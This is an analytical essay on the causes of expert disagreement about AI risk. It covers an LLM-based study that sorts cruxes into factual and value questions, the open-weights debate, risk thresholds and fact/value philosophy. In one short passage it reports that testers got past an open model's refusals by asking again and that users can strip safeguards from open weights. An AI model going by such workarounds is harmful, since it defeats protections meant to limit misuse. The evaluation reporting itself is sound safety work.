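Disagreements about current facts, forecasts and causes can be factual cruxes. A disagreement about an evaluative premise can be a value crux, and one about a definition may be merely verbal. The boundaries between the factual types are blurry. For example, the models labelled LeCun's claim about bioweapons as a claim about current facts, although it is about uplift, which is a causal matter. This doesn't affect the division between facts and values, because both types are factual.

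### How the models find disagreements

The models first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. DeepSeek and Claude do each task separately, and a third model, GPT-4.1, compares their answers and makes the final decision. If an argument has a gap, the models fill it with the premise that the speaker seems to take for granted. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would be like keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

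This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with four to seven premises each. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker. They labeled the two conclusions inconsistent in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs and searched those pairs for premises that contradict each other.

Some disagreements are only consequences of others. If settling one disagreement would make a second disappear, the second is *derivative*. A disagreement that doesn't depend on any other is a *root*.

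LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy, who thinks people can't control superintelligent AI in the long run, contradict each other on seven points. The models identified three roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Could good AI systems stop the ones that go rogue? (causal)
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that history apply to a disaster that allows no second chance? (current fact)

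The other four disagreements, such as whether developers can make AI safe by adding guardrails step by step, derive from the first root. None of the seven is about values, since both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

There may be only two roots, not three. The models contrast LeCun's claims about good AI systems and about countermeasures with the same premise from Yampolskiy, that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun accepted that premise, both disagreements would probably disappear, so they could count as one root, about whether humanity could recover from a failure.

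### When values seem to clash

Altman and Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs, but Altman isn't worried, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. The models found four roots, two causal and two evaluative:

- Will most people share the gains, or will a few people keep them? (causal)
- Will new jobs replace the lost ones without government action? (causal)
- Is the change desirable on balance, or a serious harm to social stability? (evaluative)
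- Does it call for urgent action even if the average person benefits? (evaluative)

Koçak and colleagues present Dalio and Altman as a rare pair whose disagreement is as much about values as about how the world works. But Dalio did not state either of the values attributed to him. The models inferred that he considers inequality and disenfranchisement serious harms, and that he thinks harm to many people demands emergency action even when the average person gains. They contrasted both values with Altman's remark that moving people into better jobs is desirable.

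Someone could easily hold all three views. Altman might agree that extreme inequality would be a serious harm but not expect it, in which case the two disagreements about values would follow from the causal ones. The method can therefore indicate a conflict of values where there may be none. It can also miss one that the speakers left unstated.

### The results for existential risk

Podcast guests state far more facts than values, so we would expect more disagreements about facts even if every premise were equally controversial. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the roots of disagreement with a baseline, its share of all the premises in the two arguments.

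| Type of premise | Baseline | Share of roots | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

The three factual types make up about 85% of the roots. Guests disagreed much less about the present than about what AI will do and why. Since most of the roots are factual, evidence may help narrow the debate, though evidence about the long-term future may take decades to arrive.

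The low figure for values depends on how the models separated root disagreements from derivative ones. Among all disagreements, 16.1% are evaluative, almost exactly the baseline expected from how often values came up, but the models classed many of these as consequences of something else. That judgement is difficult, as Altman and Dalio's case shows. In the existential-risk debate, DeepSeek and Claude both matched the final classification of roots and derivatives only 72.5% of the time.

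In the debate about jobs, evaluative disagreements were even rarer, at 6.7% of roots against a baseline of 15.8%. Forecasts made up almost half.

### AI companions

In the debate about AI and human relationships, by contrast, the models classed all three disagreements between Kuyda and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman as evaluative. Kuyda says that 80% of conversations with her company's chatbot make users feel better immediately. Huberman does not dispute her measurements, but he values real human interaction more and doesn't want AI to replace it.

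Evaluative disagreements make up 33.4% of all disagreements in this debate, about twice their share in the debate about existential risk. But guests also talked about values more, which raises the baseline to 25.6%. The excess of 7.8 percentage points is not statistically significant (95% interval from −4.8 to +20.6) because there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare. Causal questions were still the largest group of roots, at 42.3%.

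The choice of topics affects the overall conclusion. The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, covered only existential risk and jobs and reported no significant disagreement about moral values in either. Values became prominent only when Koçak and colleagues added a third debate, so their results for existential risk may not carry over to misuse.

### Does this apply to misuse?

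Only 16 of the 1,943 conclusions concern biological weapons and 23 concern cybersecurity. Koçak and colleagues did not compare optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on either topic. Such a comparison would have at most 44 pairs on biological weapons and 90 on cybersecurity, probably too few to show much.

Someone who is very worried about misuse, such as terrorists using chatbots, can still count as an optimist about existential risk. One of the most common arguments on the optimistic side, which eight speakers made, is that AI has no will of its own, so the danger comes from people who misuse it.

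LeCun doubted that chatbots help people design biological weapons. He also said that building one takes practical expertise that a chatbot can't provide, and that even states avoid using such weapons. Yampolskiy's argument was about controlling AI itself and didn't contradict any of these points, so comparing the two doesn't show why experts disagree about biological weapons.

The speakers are also people one host wanted to interview, not a sample of biosecurity or cybersecurity experts. The interviews span eight years, so some pairs of speakers may disagree partly because one spoke years earlier, about much weaker AI.

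### The values that nobody states

Guests left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of current facts and 5% of forecasts. The models inferred the missing premises from what would complete the argument. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that machines designed to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society. The models added the premise that this would be catastrophically undesirable, which almost nobody would dispute.

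Value disagreements about misuse are more often about amounts, such as how much medical research to give up for a small reduction in risk. An argument that AI is dangerous is complete without specifying such an amount, so the models don't need to add one. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this shows only that the models represented the summaries well. The students did not check the later step, in which the models compared the arguments and classified the disagreements.

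Conclusions about what to ban would probably reveal more disagreement about values. A speaker can argue that AI could cause a catastrophe using facts and the uncontroversial premise that catastrophes are bad. Arguing for a ban on publishing model weights also requires a view about how large a reduction in risk would justify the ban's downsides.

Researchers could test this with the podcast data, which contain 157 conclusions about regulation. The models labelled 38 of these optimistic and 65 pessimistic, which makes 2,470 possible pairs of opposing conclusions, slightly more than in the debate about jobs. Koçak and colleagues have published their code and data, but other researchers would need to sort the conclusions again by whether the speaker wants more or less regulation.

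Counting disagreements also doesn't show which ones matter for a decision. Suppose two experts disagree about nine factual questions and one question of values, which is whether governments may ever restrict the publication of research. By count, 90% of their disagreement is factual. But settling all nine factual questions would not persuade the expert who opposes every restriction to support a ban on publication.

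### The authors' replies

Koçak and colleagues anticipate the objection that they have mistaken silence about values for agreement. They first reply that the models recover unstated values, and that these do appear as disagreements in the companionship debate. This is good evidence that the method can detect a conflict of values when the conclusions are about values, as Huberman's was. It is weaker evidence that the method would detect different views on what downsides are acceptable when neither speaker had mentioned them.

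Their second reply is that FRI's adversarial collaboration, which brought opponents together for eight weeks, also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal beliefs, even though unstated values had "every opportunity to surface" there. That opportunity was limited, because the participants spent their time on forecasts and did not have to agree on a policy.

The appeal therefore supports the narrower claim that people give different probabilities of catastrophe mainly because they hold different factual beliefs. It doesn't show that they would agree about policy if they agreed on the probability. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also leave open how much "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and argument, shaped people's beliefs. If someone doubts the danger partly because they dislike regulation,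 both studies would record a disagreement about facts.

### Asking about facts, values and policies together

A more direct test is to ask the same experts for their factual estimates, their values and the policies they support. In 1996, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialist economists at 40 leading American research universities for *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), and received replies from 65 labour economists and 69 experts on taxation and public spending. The respondents rated their support for policies such as a higher minimum wage, estimated quantities such as how many jobs the increase would eliminate, and answered general questions about values, such as whether equality matters more than efficiency.

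The economists' policy views were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. The correlation between values and policy views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was typically 0.53 for the labour economists and 0.35 for the others. Correlations between estimates and policy views were substantially weaker, even when economic theory suggested that the estimate should matter. Values were still generally more closely related to policy views when Fuchs and colleagues considered several estimates together.

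An earlier survey of 50 health economists by Fuchs had a similar result. They largely agreed about what determines people's health but disagreed about health policy, and their few factual disagreements did not seem to explain the disagreement about policy. Both surveys contradict the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that policy disagreements usually come from different judgements about facts.

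On the podcast, only 6.7% of the root disagreements about AI and jobs were about values. Among labour economists, values were the better guide to what people wanted governments to do. The two studies covered different people and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they are what one would expect if people disagree about predictions because of facts and about policies because of values.

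The economists' survey may exaggerate the role of values. One of its values questions was about redistributing income, and someone who wants more redistribution will also support higher welfare payments, so part of the correlation comes from overlap between the questions. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that answers to their values questions could be seen as general policy preferences. They also found weak correlations between values and factual estimates, and could not tell which influenced the other.

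In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both economic forecasts and policy preferences. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), their respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive. Both are factual questions, so the finding doesn't show how much values matter. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Different forecasts or different values could explain this difference.

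*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) points to differences in knowledge instead. In that survey, the AI experts who were least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Unfamiliarity may make people less worried, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about safety. FRI's sceptics hardly changed their forecasts after studying the arguments, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain their views.

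*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 attendees answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about a book on AI extinction. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose to 96%. The respondents were a self-selected audience rather than a panel of experts, and the question about priority didn't mention any trade-offs.

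Nobody seems to have asked experts on biological weapons or cyberattacks all three kinds of question. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about probabilities and responsibility, but not about what they would give up to reduce the risk. Researchers who add that question could avoid the economists' problem by asking about specific trade-offs before mentioning any policy. For example, they could ask how many months' delay to a new vaccine experts would accept for a given reduction in the chance of an attack.

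## Which value questions remain once the probabilities are agreed?

Suppose two experts on AI misuse agree on every forecast, including how many attacks to expect, how many people each would kill, what each restriction would achieve, and how much research it would delay. They could still want different policies, because forecasts don't determine which risks are worth taking or who should bear them.

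### Five value cruxes

Suppose a restriction would cause 200 deaths a year by delaying new medicines, but would also remove a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills a million people, which saves 100 lives a year on average. Someone who counts every life equally will reject it. But people insure their houses, even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, because they couldn't cope with the loss, and someone may accept the restriction for the same reason. This argument is partly factual, because if a million sudden deaths would also bring down hospitals and governments, the forecast should have included that. The rest is a preference for avoiding one huge disaster over avoiding the same number of scattered deaths. The best objection to that preference is that a patient who dies waiting for a medicine loses as much as the victim of an attack.

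Some regulators treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of an accident that kills ten people. For an accident that kills a hundred times as many, the rule divides the allowed chance by 100², to one in a billion. Dividing by 100 would have kept the average number of deaths the same, so the rule is a hundred times stricter about the larger accident.

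The experts may also disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Suppose both see a 10% chance that a new model would help attackers substantially. The developer can release it if critics have to show that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that it is safe. Developers know their models best and profit from them, which is a reason to ask them for the proof. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open models so far isn't evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, because it is some evidence about older models, though little evidence about much more capable ones. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool will never help a murderer, and a strict demand for such proof would block almost everything, including benefits that people would never know they had missed.

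Openness can also conflict with security. RAND published nine proposed safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks in August 2026. Their lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access to biological data, so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, points out that such limits could slow science. Even if two people agree on how much the limits would slow it, one may think that knowledge belongs to everybody and that no committee should decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. The other may think that a researcher who has to fill in a form loses very little compared with the victims of an epidemic.

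The worst attacks raise the question of whether extinction is worse than its death toll implies. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future generations. Others reply that people who never exist can't miss their lives, and that if we count everyone who might ever live, a tiny risk of extinction will outweigh any suffering today. The answer can change which safeguard to fund. A safeguard that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves an average of 800,000 of today's eight billion people. One that lowers the risk of an attack that kills 100 million by one percentage point saves an average of a million. The second safeguard saves more people alive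 today, but the first is better if extinction is more than 1.25 times as bad as its death toll implies.

Finally, two policies can do the same total harm but to different people. Limits on open models burden researchers and small companies that can't pay for closed ones, while an epidemic would kill people who had never used AI. One expert may want whoever creates the risk to pay for reducing it, while another may think the public should compensate those who lose from a restriction, since everybody gains from fewer attacks. Some existing rules give certain people extra protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

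### Three decision rules

People can also agree on the forecasts and still follow different rules for deciding. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model, and everyone accepts the same estimates of how many lives this would save through better research and how much it would raise the chance of an attack that kills a million people. Here are three possible rules:

- Expected value: publish if the model saves more lives than it costs on average.
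- Fixed limit: publish unless this adds more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of the attack.
- Strict precaution: publish only if the developer can show that this adds nothing to the chance of the attack.

The table applies them to three invented models.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added annual chance of the attack | 0.02% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Lives lost a year on average | 200 | 50 | 50 |
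| Lives saved a year | 500 | 20 | 500 |
| **Expected value** | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| **Fixed limit** | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| **Strict precaution** | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

Choosing by expected value saves the most lives over many decisions if the forecasts are right. But if publishing model X added 0.06 percentage points to the risk, three times the forecast, it would cause an average of 600 deaths a year and the verdict would be wrong. Two experts who agree may both be wrong by a factor of three, which is a small error in a field where forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large outbreak can differ by a factor of 200.

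A fixed limit requires less forecasting, because nobody has to estimate the benefits each time. Koessler and colleagues also value it because it protects against motivated reasoning. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. They think whoever sets the limit should consider the benefits when setting it. The drawback is that a model can pass even if it causes more deaths than it prevents, as model Y does. Ten models that each added 0.009 percentage points would also pass, and together they would add 0.09.

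Existing risk limits give little guidance on where to set a limit for AI. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations. The British limit is 100,000 times as lenient, though differences between the activities may justify some of the gap.

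The best case for precaution is that forecasts of unprecedented events are mostly guesses, and that society can recover more easily from missing a useful model than from a million deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong precautionary rules forbid every option, including doing nothing. Withholding model Z leads to 500 deaths a year, so a rule against causing deaths would forbid withholding it too. Another version of precaution, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help here because the attack could happen whether or not the developer publishes.

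Many industries combine these rules by setting two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This avoids some of the odd results in the table, but someone still has to choose both limits and decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

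### Should a capable model's weights be public?

In July 2026 there were reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defended open weights, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed it. Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*.

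Amodei also opposed a ban, arguing that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. If he is right, *d*, the amount by which the ban reduces the risk, is close to zero, and nobody who cares only about misuse should want it. His position differs from the letter's more on how dangerous open models are and what developers should have to do before releasing one.

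Much of this is factual, including how much risk a new open model adds to the tools attackers already have. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's CAISI also assessed one of these models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier. A new open model therefore mainly adds access without safeguards, often at a lower price. It adds less if attackers can already download something similar. According to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a limit on American developers alone might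 achieve little.

It is close to settled that safeguards do not survive release. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. One model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Amodei mentions new training methods that might make open models safer, so this could change.

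The two sides disagree most about defenders. The letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix flaws when a model is open. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to help attackers more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Both could be right, since software companies can release a fix much faster than anyone can vaccinate a country. Amodei wants tests before release to answer such questions. Tests can show what a model would do for an attacker, but not how fast hospitals and software companies would respond.

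If the two sides settled all this, they would still have to decide how much it matters that a step can't be undone. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Suppose instead that testers needed six months to find out for certain whether a model was dangerous, and everyone agreed there was a 5% chance it was. Publishing a safe model six months earlier would save 600 lives, and publishing a dangerous one would cause 10,000 deaths. On average, publishing now would save 570 lives (95% of 600) and cause 500 deaths (5% of 10,000), so expected value narrowly favours publishing.

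This calculation already accounts for the fact that nobody can recall the weights, because the 10,000 deaths include all the later harm. Someone may still think an irreversible mistake is worse than a correctable one with the same death toll, perhaps because it takes the choice away from future people. If they consider it one and a half times as bad, the 500 becomes 750 and they will prefer to wait. A critic can reply that this counts the same harm twice.

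The other value question is how much independence from a few companies is worth. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but still thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of private companies decide who may work with the most advanced models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change also considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Amodei worries about concentrated power too, but his greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. So the two sides partly share a value but disagree about what threatens it.

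Whether open weights spread power when few organisations can afford to train such models is also a factual question. To isolate the value question, we could ask supporters of a release how much added risk would make them oppose it. A supporter who names a figure is trading independence against safety, while one who says no figure would be high enough treats independence as a right. We could also ask opponents whether they would still object if the model added no risk at all, since anyone who would has a reason other than misuse.

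Financial interests might explain some of the disagreement about open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps to predict its position. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while chip makers such as Nvidia earn more when there are more models. Business interests don't explain everything, since OpenAI signed the letter supporting open weights even though it sells closed models. Its president, Greg Brockman, then warned in August about open models with advanced hacking skills. These positions are compatible because someone can support open weights in general and still oppose a particular release.

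### Who should choose the acceptable risk?

AI companies face the same mixture of facts and values when they write safety frameworks, the policies that state when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most frameworks use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, such as give novices substantial help with a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first, then deriving the capability threshold from it.

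Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and researchers estimate that this chance rises by 0.002 points for every percentage point the model adds to novices' success rate in the laboratory. The model would then need stronger safeguards once it raised the success rate by five points. A government that accepts ten times the risk would set the capability threshold at 50 points on the same evidence. If new research showed that each point added to the success rate raises the risk by 0.004 points, the first government would lower its threshold to 2.5 points without changing its values.

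The first number in this example is a choice, and the others are estimates. Companies usually publish only the resulting capability threshold, and sometimes they don't publish one at all. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies. OpenAI's describes abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with Google DeepMind's wording at only 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework did not define "severe harm". The paper recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

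A company can also make a model look safer by choosing what to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that many developers assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be the company's previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, every release seems to add little risk, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. Deciding which baseline people are entitled to is a value judgment, even when experts agree on the size of the increase.

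Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because a company keeps the profits from a release while other people bear most of the danger. Aviation already works this way. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft makers, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen.

Companies understand their models better than officials do and can change a policy faster, and a badly informed regulator might set a limit that blocks useful models without stopping attackers. These are mostly reasons to let companies help with the estimates, not to give them more of the choice. Knowing how a model works doesn't give a company any special authority to decide how many strangers it may put at risk. Governments also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about who might attack. As in the Denver bullet dispute,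 officials could make the value judgement and leave the estimates to technical experts.

Even a national regulator has limited authority over this choice, because an epidemic that starts in one country can kill people in countries whose voters had no say. Because risk estimates are still poor, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. Companies can't avoid the choice in the meantime, since any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down.

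### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People don't always need to settle their values before they act. On 4 June 2026, AI executives, scientists and security experts called on Congress in an open letter to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Ben Brooks, another signatory, wrote that the letter joined "unusual bedfellows" (Berkman Klein, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026).

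They could support screening for different reasons. Someone who expects AI to teach novices virology can support it because a chatbot can't perform the step that screening guards. People who doubt that AI will do this can still support screening, since scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from DNA more than twenty years ago. The letter calls the evidence about AI's present effect mixed and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". DNA suppliers that already screen their orders may want their competitors to do the same. Supporters of open models may prefer checks on DNA to checks on model weights. For instance, the research group EleutherAI signed the open-weights letter, and its head of policy, Aviya Skowron, signed this one.

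AI companies may also have a self-interested reason, since DNA suppliers would do most of the screening. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted that the companies' chief executives were asking for protection against a threat their own technology had helped to create.

Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In 1995 he described how judges with different moral theories can agree on the result of a case, and often on a modest reason for it, without resolving their disagreement about theory. This lets people act together without giving up their deepest commitments. An agreement supported by several independent reasons can also last if one of them turns out to be wrong. For example, if new trials showed that AI gives novices no help, many of the signatories would still want screening.

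Such an agreement weakens when people have to settle the details. The letter asks suppliers to check customers and keep records of their orders, but leaves open how strict the checks should be, how long to keep the records, and who should pay. Someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic may accept checks that delay research by weeks, while someone who supports screening because it is a small burden may accept a delay of only a day. Their different reasons didn't matter when they signed, but would then lead them to want different laws.

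Agreement on testing AI models could also leave a value question open. Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and the open-weights letter favours rigorous evaluation, though it warns against premature restrictions. The two sides could agree on a set of tests without deciding what should happen to an open model that fails one. They would still have to judge how much danger justifies keeping its weights private.

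## Can facts and values be fully separated?

Forecasting surveys and the threshold formula are both based on the assumption that experts can estimate the facts while somebody else supplies the values. Most philosophers who specialise in the subject doubt that science can be free of values, though Matthew Brown notes that the consensus isn't complete. Some of their objections have good answers when applied to AI misuse, but others show where the separation will be incomplete.

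### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never makes certain. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

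Suppose a company has to decide whether to accept that its new model gives attackers no dangerous help. Let *p* be the probability that this is true, *a* the loss from wrongly accepting it, and *b* the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average and rejecting it costs *p* × *b*, so the company should accept it only if

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the company needs to be more than 50% sure before accepting it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the company needs to be more than 99% sure.

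The cut-off for statistical significance involves the same choice. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the result for growing cells narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off but would have passed a 10% one. A looser cut-off catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms, so choosing a cut-off requires deciding whether missed dangers or false alarms are worse.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet vaccinating a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits them both, but they can both use the same probability.

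Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was weighty and that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

Forecasting tournaments offer a more practical answer. Under the Brier score, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting exactly what they believe, however terrible the event would be. But this incentive is very weak for rare events. If someone believes that the chance of an attack is 0.1% but reports 1%, ten times higher, to be on the safe side, their expected penalty rises by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081.

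### The judgements behind a probability

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. People who see only the conclusion can't correct for those choices.

Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who tested whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer protects the public but may burden industry with needless rules,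 and ignoring the borderline growths does the opposite. Hiding the doses from the pathologists couldn't spare them this choice, because the higher doses caused visible liver damage.

Scientists also disagreed about what the tumours meant. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others assumed that smaller doses reduce the risk of cancer without eliminating it. The study couldn't settle this because 50 female rats at each dose were too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

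Data on misuse can require similar judgements. When researchers reread the records of Active Site's DNA task, they roughly halved the count of people who could have succeeded with the components they used. Nothing suggests that values influenced either count. But the lower count makes it more plausible that better advice from AI would help novices, so counting too many or too few could affect policy.

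Surveys that ask for probabilities don't require anyone to accept or reject a hypothesis, but their organisers still make choices that affect the result. For example, FRI's "human-caused" epidemics may include laboratory accidents, and Righetti's model leaves out states and large groups. Organisers also choose how to summarise the answers. When a few high answers pull the average far above the median, an organiser who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm has a reason to publish the average.

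The choice of question affects what a forecast is useful for, but not whether it is accurate. If the chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3%, it is 0.3% whatever led FRI to ask about it. The danger is that a minister will misread the figure as the chance of a terrorist attack. Choices about what to include in a model are more serious, because leaving out an important route to disaster makes the estimate of total risk too low.

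Douglas thinks that values help people decide how much evidence to demand, but can't take the place of evidence. For example, wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

### Can careful wording remove the problem?

The philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed that scientists hedge their claims until hardly any doubt remains. They can give a range, report the results of several models, or state an assumption, as in "if dioxin has no safe dose, then...". Once a claim is as certain as "coal burns", scientists don't need to consider how bad it would be if they were wrong.

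Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, object that very few useful claims can be that certain. They imagine a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, which is too vague to act on. Similarly, a forecast that AI will add between zero and five percentage points to the annual chance of a large epidemic would not help someone who supports a restriction only if it reduces the risk by at least 0.2 points.

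A wide range can still be enough when the decision isn't close. If experts agree that a restriction would reduce the risk by between 0.5 and 3 points, and everyone's threshold is below 0.2, they don't need a more precise estimate. Ward and Creel think hedging is often justified for a different reason, which is that it lets a scientific claim rest on standards the public shares, even if it doesn't make the claim free of values.

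Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that advisers can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. One such reason might be that the form they have to fill in has room for only one number. An expert who thinks the risk is between 0.1% and 1% then has to pick a number, and may pick the higher one because underestimating the danger seems worse. Asking for a range as well would reduce this problem.

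### Words that describe and judge at once

Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that facts and values are entangled in ordinary words. A historian can call a king cruel to describe him, but a parent who calls a teacher cruel is also criticising the teacher. Philosophers call words like this *thick ethical concepts*.

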